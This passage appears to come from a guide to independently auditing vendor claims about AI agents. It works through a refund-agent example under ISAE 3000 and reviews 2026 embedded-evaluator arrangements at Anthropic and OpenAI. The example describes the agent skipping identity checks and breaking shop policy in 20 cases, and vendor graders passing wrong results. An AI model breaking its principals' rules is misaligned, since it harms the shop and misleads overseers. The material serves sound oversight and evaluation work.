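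An auditor can't avoid this problem by accurately measuring a useless figure. If the criteria are unsuitable and the client won't change them, ISAE 3000 forbids the auditor to accept the work as an assurance engagement, unless the law requires the auditor to accept it. An auditor who discovers the problem later has to consider withdrawing, and one who continues must issue a qualified or adverse conclusion or decline to give one. These rules partly answer the objection that checking a vendor's claim lets the vendor choose its own test.

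For the refund agent, the main dispute is whether "correctly" includes following the shop's policy. The vendor's test checked only the final database. The shop assumed that an agent that skips identity checks isn't working correctly, and the completeness test supports that reading. But a vendor that advertised only correct payments could reasonably object to the stricter reading. The parties have to settle this before anyone grades a case, because once cases are graded, each side will know which reading helps it.

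### Choosing the evidence

The kind of evidence an auditor needs depends on the claim.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Cost | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's report | What the vendor measured and how | A few hours of reading | The vendor chose the tasks, the criterion and which run to publish |
| Public benchmark | How the agent compares with others on the same tasks | Little, if results already exist | Tasks may be faulty, models may have trained on the answers, and the work may differ from the buyer's |
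| Private held-out tasks | Success on tasks the vendor could not prepare for | Days or weeks to write and check them | Simulated customers and tools may behave unlike real ones, and the tasks stop being private once the vendor can read them |
| Production logs | Success on one buyer's real requests in one period | Staff time for grading, and access to records | Conversations may be missing, and the vendor may have changed the agent since |
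| Live trial | Whether the buyer or its customers are better off | Weeks of work, with real mistakes along the way | The staff, season or version in the trial may be untypical |

The claim about November is about what the agent did for this shop, so production logs are the right evidence, and a live trial would add little. A claim that the agent "halves complaints" would need a trial. A shop that hasn't bought the agent yet has no logs of its own, so the closest substitute is to test the agent on private tasks built from the shop's old requests and then do a silent run.

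An auditor can sometimes reject a claim using evidence that is easy to get. If the vendor's report shows that the vendor counted every customer it didn't hear from as a correct refund, the auditor can conclude without further testing that the 90% figure doesn't support the advertisement.

When two sources conflict, ISAE 3000 requires the auditor to work out what further checks would resolve the conflict. Averaging the sources is a mistake. A gap between 90% on the vendor's tasks and 82% on the shop's log might come from harder requests, a stricter grader or a newer version of the agent, and each cause would mean something different to the next buyer.

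### Deciding how much assurance to give

ISAE 3000 defines two levels of assurance. For *reasonable* assurance, the auditor reduces the risk of wrongly approving a misstated claim to an acceptably low level and gives a direct opinion on the result. For *limited* assurance, the auditor does less work, accepts a higher risk, and reports only whether anything came to their attention that suggests a material misstatement, meaning an error large enough to affect readers' decisions.

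Limited assurance on the refund agent might involve reading the vendor's test report, recalculating the 90% success rate (450 out of 500), interviewing the engineer who ran the test and regrading 40 logged requests. If the agent's true success rate were 80%, a check of 40 requests would fail to refute the 90% claim nearly three times in four. A buyer who reads "nothing came to our attention" should therefore ask how much the auditor checked. The standard requires limited assurance to be meaningful, which it defines as raising readers' confidence by a clearly more than inconsequential amount, and it is doubtful that checking 40 requests would do that.

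Reasonable assurance requires a larger sample and some examination of the vendor's internal controls. For an AI system, those controls would include limits on who can change the model or its instructions, and the tests the vendor runs before releasing a change.

Before seeing any results, the auditor writes down the sample size, the formula for the interval, the treatment of unclear cases and the size of error that would matter to the shop. The formula must be chosen in advance because two common ones give different verdicts on 348 successes in 400. Under a similar rule, accountants may agree to change the terms of an engagement only if there is a reasonable justification, and may not disregard evidence obtained before the change. A vendor that learns of skipped identity checks halfway through the audit can't have the policy condition removed for that reason.

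### Obtaining access

To check refunds, the auditor needs the conversation logs, read access to the order database, the payment provider's records, the shop's policy as it stood in November, and a list of the agent's versions. The auditor doesn't need to see the model's internal workings. If the client offers only transcripts and the auditor doesn't expect to reach a conclusion from them, under ISAE 3000 the auditor should decline the engagement.

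An auditor can check the vendor's own tests, which Lam and colleagues call indirect verification, or run new ones, which they call direct assessment. Their procedure relies on indirect verification. It takes less work when a company has many systems, and they argue that auditors who run the tests themselves may be too close to them to judge them impartially. The case for indirect verification is weaker when the claim is about task success. Re-running the graders on Terminal-Bench overturned 16 recorded passes, which nobody could have discovered by reading the results. An auditor who runs tests can preserve some impartiality by having one team grade the cases and another review the grading.

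### Who pays, who picks and who may redact

The most prominent current experiments in outside access are at the largest AI developers. They mainly concern the risk that models cause serious harm, rather than whether a product does its job. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that the company had begun giving "employee-like access" to a team from METR. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside assessors: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce.

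AI risk is harder to audit than refunds. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" AI risk is premature because companies don't make standardised claims about it that anyone could cleanly confirm or refute. A claim that an agent gets 90% of refunds right can be standardised and tested in that way, but auditing it would raise much the same disputes over money, selection and secrecy.

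Lam and colleagues consider an auditor independent if it has no contract with the company under audit, or if the company pays the fee under strict safeguards against conflicts of interest, as is normal in financial auditing. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. But *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years, and Accenture is already the largest user of Anthropic's coding product, Claude Code. Anthropic said the money should come from pooled or government sources, but that neither exists yet.

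Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes an arrangement in which the non-profit accepts no payment from OpenAI, which covers only computing costs, equipment and workspace. An auditor that refuses a fee can still have other ties to the company it audits. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that accountants' rules would probably disqualify many METR staff from auditing Anthropic, and quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies.

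The shop could avoid depending on the vendor by paying for the audit itself, but it would gain from a bad result if that entitled it to a refund. The fairest arrangement is probably for both sides to agree on the auditor and the plan, with a fixed fee regardless of the result.

It matters who picks the sample, because a vendor that chooses which month to hand over can choose its best one. The assessors embedded at OpenAI don't have a free choice. According to an OpenAI announcement quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), METR will first examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run (training in which a model earns rewards for good results). OpenAI specified the run, and METR decides what to investigate within it. Transluce can ask for more access during its six-week pilot, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce may publish what it asked for,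 what OpenAI refused and how that affected its conclusions.

Access to people can matter as much as access to records. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports criticism that only two of OpenAI's assessors seem free to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. In the refund example, the auditor would want to interview the shop's staff, who know which mistakes they quietly correct.

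Anthropic's power to redact evaluators' reports has changed quickly. It could veto publication of METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) or remove any part of it, although it removed nothing. Boero (2026) reports in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that under the October arrangement Anthropic has no veto but can still require some redactions.

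Anthropic redacted parts of METR's November report on how much AI speeds up the company's own research. A British parliamentary committee asked for the unredacted version. White (2026) refused on the company's behalf in a letter to the committee, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, because the details could help competitors, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". Lam and colleagues cite an older name for this problem, the "regress of mistrust", in which people who didn't trust the company now have to trust an auditor whose work they can't check.

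The assessors' main protection is the right to describe what is missing. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR says it could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing information. Apollo Research may not publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal, according to the terms Mowshowitz quotes.

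A refund audit needs much less secrecy. The shop already holds the payment records, and the counts reveal little about how the agent works. The contract can let the vendor correct factual errors before publication, as Lam and colleagues suggest, and remove customers' details. It shouldn't let the vendor remove the counts, the criterion or the opinion.

### Drawing the sample and grading it again

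Suppose the November log holds 6,000 requests within the agent's authority. The auditor first checks that the log is complete. Its refunds should match the payment provider's list, and its number of conversations should match the chat software's count. A refund with no logged conversation means the log has gaps, and the missing cases may not be typical.

The vendor then gives the auditor a fixed list of request numbers and a copy of the records. The auditor draws 400 of these numbers at random only after receiving both, because otherwise someone could alter the records of the chosen cases. Rare but serious requests, such as those from possible impostors, need a separate sample.

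Two reviewers grade every case separately, without seeing the vendor's verdicts. They look up the order, the policy and the payment, and write down whether the end state is correct before they read the agent's closing message, which might sway them. Then they check the trajectory for rules the agent broke. At ten minutes a case, the two of them need about 133 hours. If the vendor had claimed that its agent outperforms staff, the auditor could mix in requests that staff had handled, much as METR mixed human-written patches with AI-written ones.

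Some disagreements are mistakes, which the reviewers can settle by looking again. Others result from a gap in the criterion, such as a policy that doesn't specify whether the day of delivery counts towards the 30 days. The shop has to decide, and the reviewers then apply its answer to all 400 cases, including the ones they had agreed on.

Suppose the reviewers disagree on 16 cases, settle 12, and can't settle the other four because a customer's photograph is missing. The plan counts unclear cases as failures. The final count is 348 correct end states, but the agent broke the policy in 20 of those, leaving 328 that were correct and followed the policy. If the four unclear cases had counted as full successes, the totals would have been 352 and 332, and neither verdict would have changed. The auditor should report this because it shows that the conclusion doesn't depend on how those four cases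 are counted.

The auditor should also run the vendor's grading program on the same 400 cases. If it passes 360, or 90%, the shop's requests are about as easy for the agent as the vendor's were. The three-point gap must then come from the grader, which might have passed 20 wrong results and failed 8 right ones. The vendor can fix the grader, and other buyers can expect the same gap.

### Two opinions on the same 400 cases

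If "correctly" refers only to the end state, the auditor could sign this:

> We graded 400 randomly chosen requests from November 2026 against the shop's payment and order records. The agent reached the result required by the refund policy in 348 of them (87%, 95% interval 83.7% to 90.3%). This evidence neither refutes nor confirms the vendor's claim of at least 90%, so we express no conclusion on it. The agent broke the shop's policy on the way to the result in 20 of the 348 cases, but the agreed criterion does not cover such violations.

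If "correctly" also requires the agent to follow the policy, the opinion becomes:

> We graded 400 randomly chosen requests from November 2026 against the shop's payment and order records and its refund policy. The agent reached the required result and followed the policy in 328 of them (82%, 95% confidence interval 78.2% to 85.8%). In our opinion, the vendor's claim of at least 90% success is materially misstated for this shop and period.

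Accountants would call the first opinion a disclaimer and the second an adverse conclusion. Both rest on the same 400 cases, so the 90% claim fails only if "correctly" includes following the policy. The first opinion still mentions the 20 violations, because a shop that learned of them later could fairly say the report had misled it. Both opinions need an attachment with the criterion, the plan, the counts, the auditor's fee and any limits on access. Lam and colleagues also want every report to include a statement on independence and the level of assurance.

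A vendor might advertise the first opinion as "independent auditors found nothing to contradict our 90%", so the contract should forbid quoting it in part. The auditor also could not turn the opinion into limited assurance by writing that nothing had come to their attention, because an observed rate of 87% is something they should notice. ISAE 3000 requires an auditor in that position to do further work until they can conclude either that a material misstatement is unlikely or that there is one.

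The plan has to provide in advance for any further work, which means testing more cases. It can allow for a second sample of fixed size and split the 5% risk of a wrong rejection between the two stages by using a 97.5% interval at each. The first interval would then run from 83.2% to 90.8%, which is still inconclusive. If a second sample of 1,600 also gave 87%, its interval would run from 85.1% to 88.9%, and the auditor could sign an adverse conclusion even under the lenient criterion.

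### Repeating the audit after changes

The comparison with accounting is weakest once the audited period is over. Last year's accounts add up to the same total every time, but an agent may handle the same request differently tomorrow, so even a perfect audit of November's log covers only one of the ways the month could have gone. Vendors also update their systems far more often than companies change their bookkeeping. If this vendor installs a new model on 1 December, the auditor's opinion remains true of November but may be of little use to a shop that signs up in January.

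How soon an opinion goes out of date depends on what changed.

| Change | What the auditor should repeat |
|---|---|
| New model, or new instructions for it | A fresh random sample, graded in full |
| New refund policy | The review of the criterion, then a fresh sample |
| New payment or order software | A check that reported refunds match real payments, then a small sample |
| New grading program at the vendor | The comparison of its verdicts with the auditor's on cases already graded |
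| No known change | A small sample at regular intervals |

For the regular check, about 90 cases are usually enough to notice a fall in the success rate from 90% to 80%, but a shop that would be hurt by a three-point drop can't rely on a quarterly check that small. Full audits can be less frequent if the vendor has good controls. If nobody can change the model without recording a test and notifying customers, the auditor can examine those records and grade new cases only when something has changed.

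Two of METR's reporting practices are useful for auditors. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that its assessment covered 16 February to 16 March. METR (2026) also reviewed another report, which it expected Anthropic to revise, and published both its original and updated reviews with an appendix on the differences. A refund auditor who corrects an opinion should likewise publish both versions and list the differences, so that a shop that relied on the first version can see what changed.

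Lam and colleagues end their procedure with a certificate. For an agent, the certificate should state the version, settings and period it covers, and it should expire when the vendor replaces the model.
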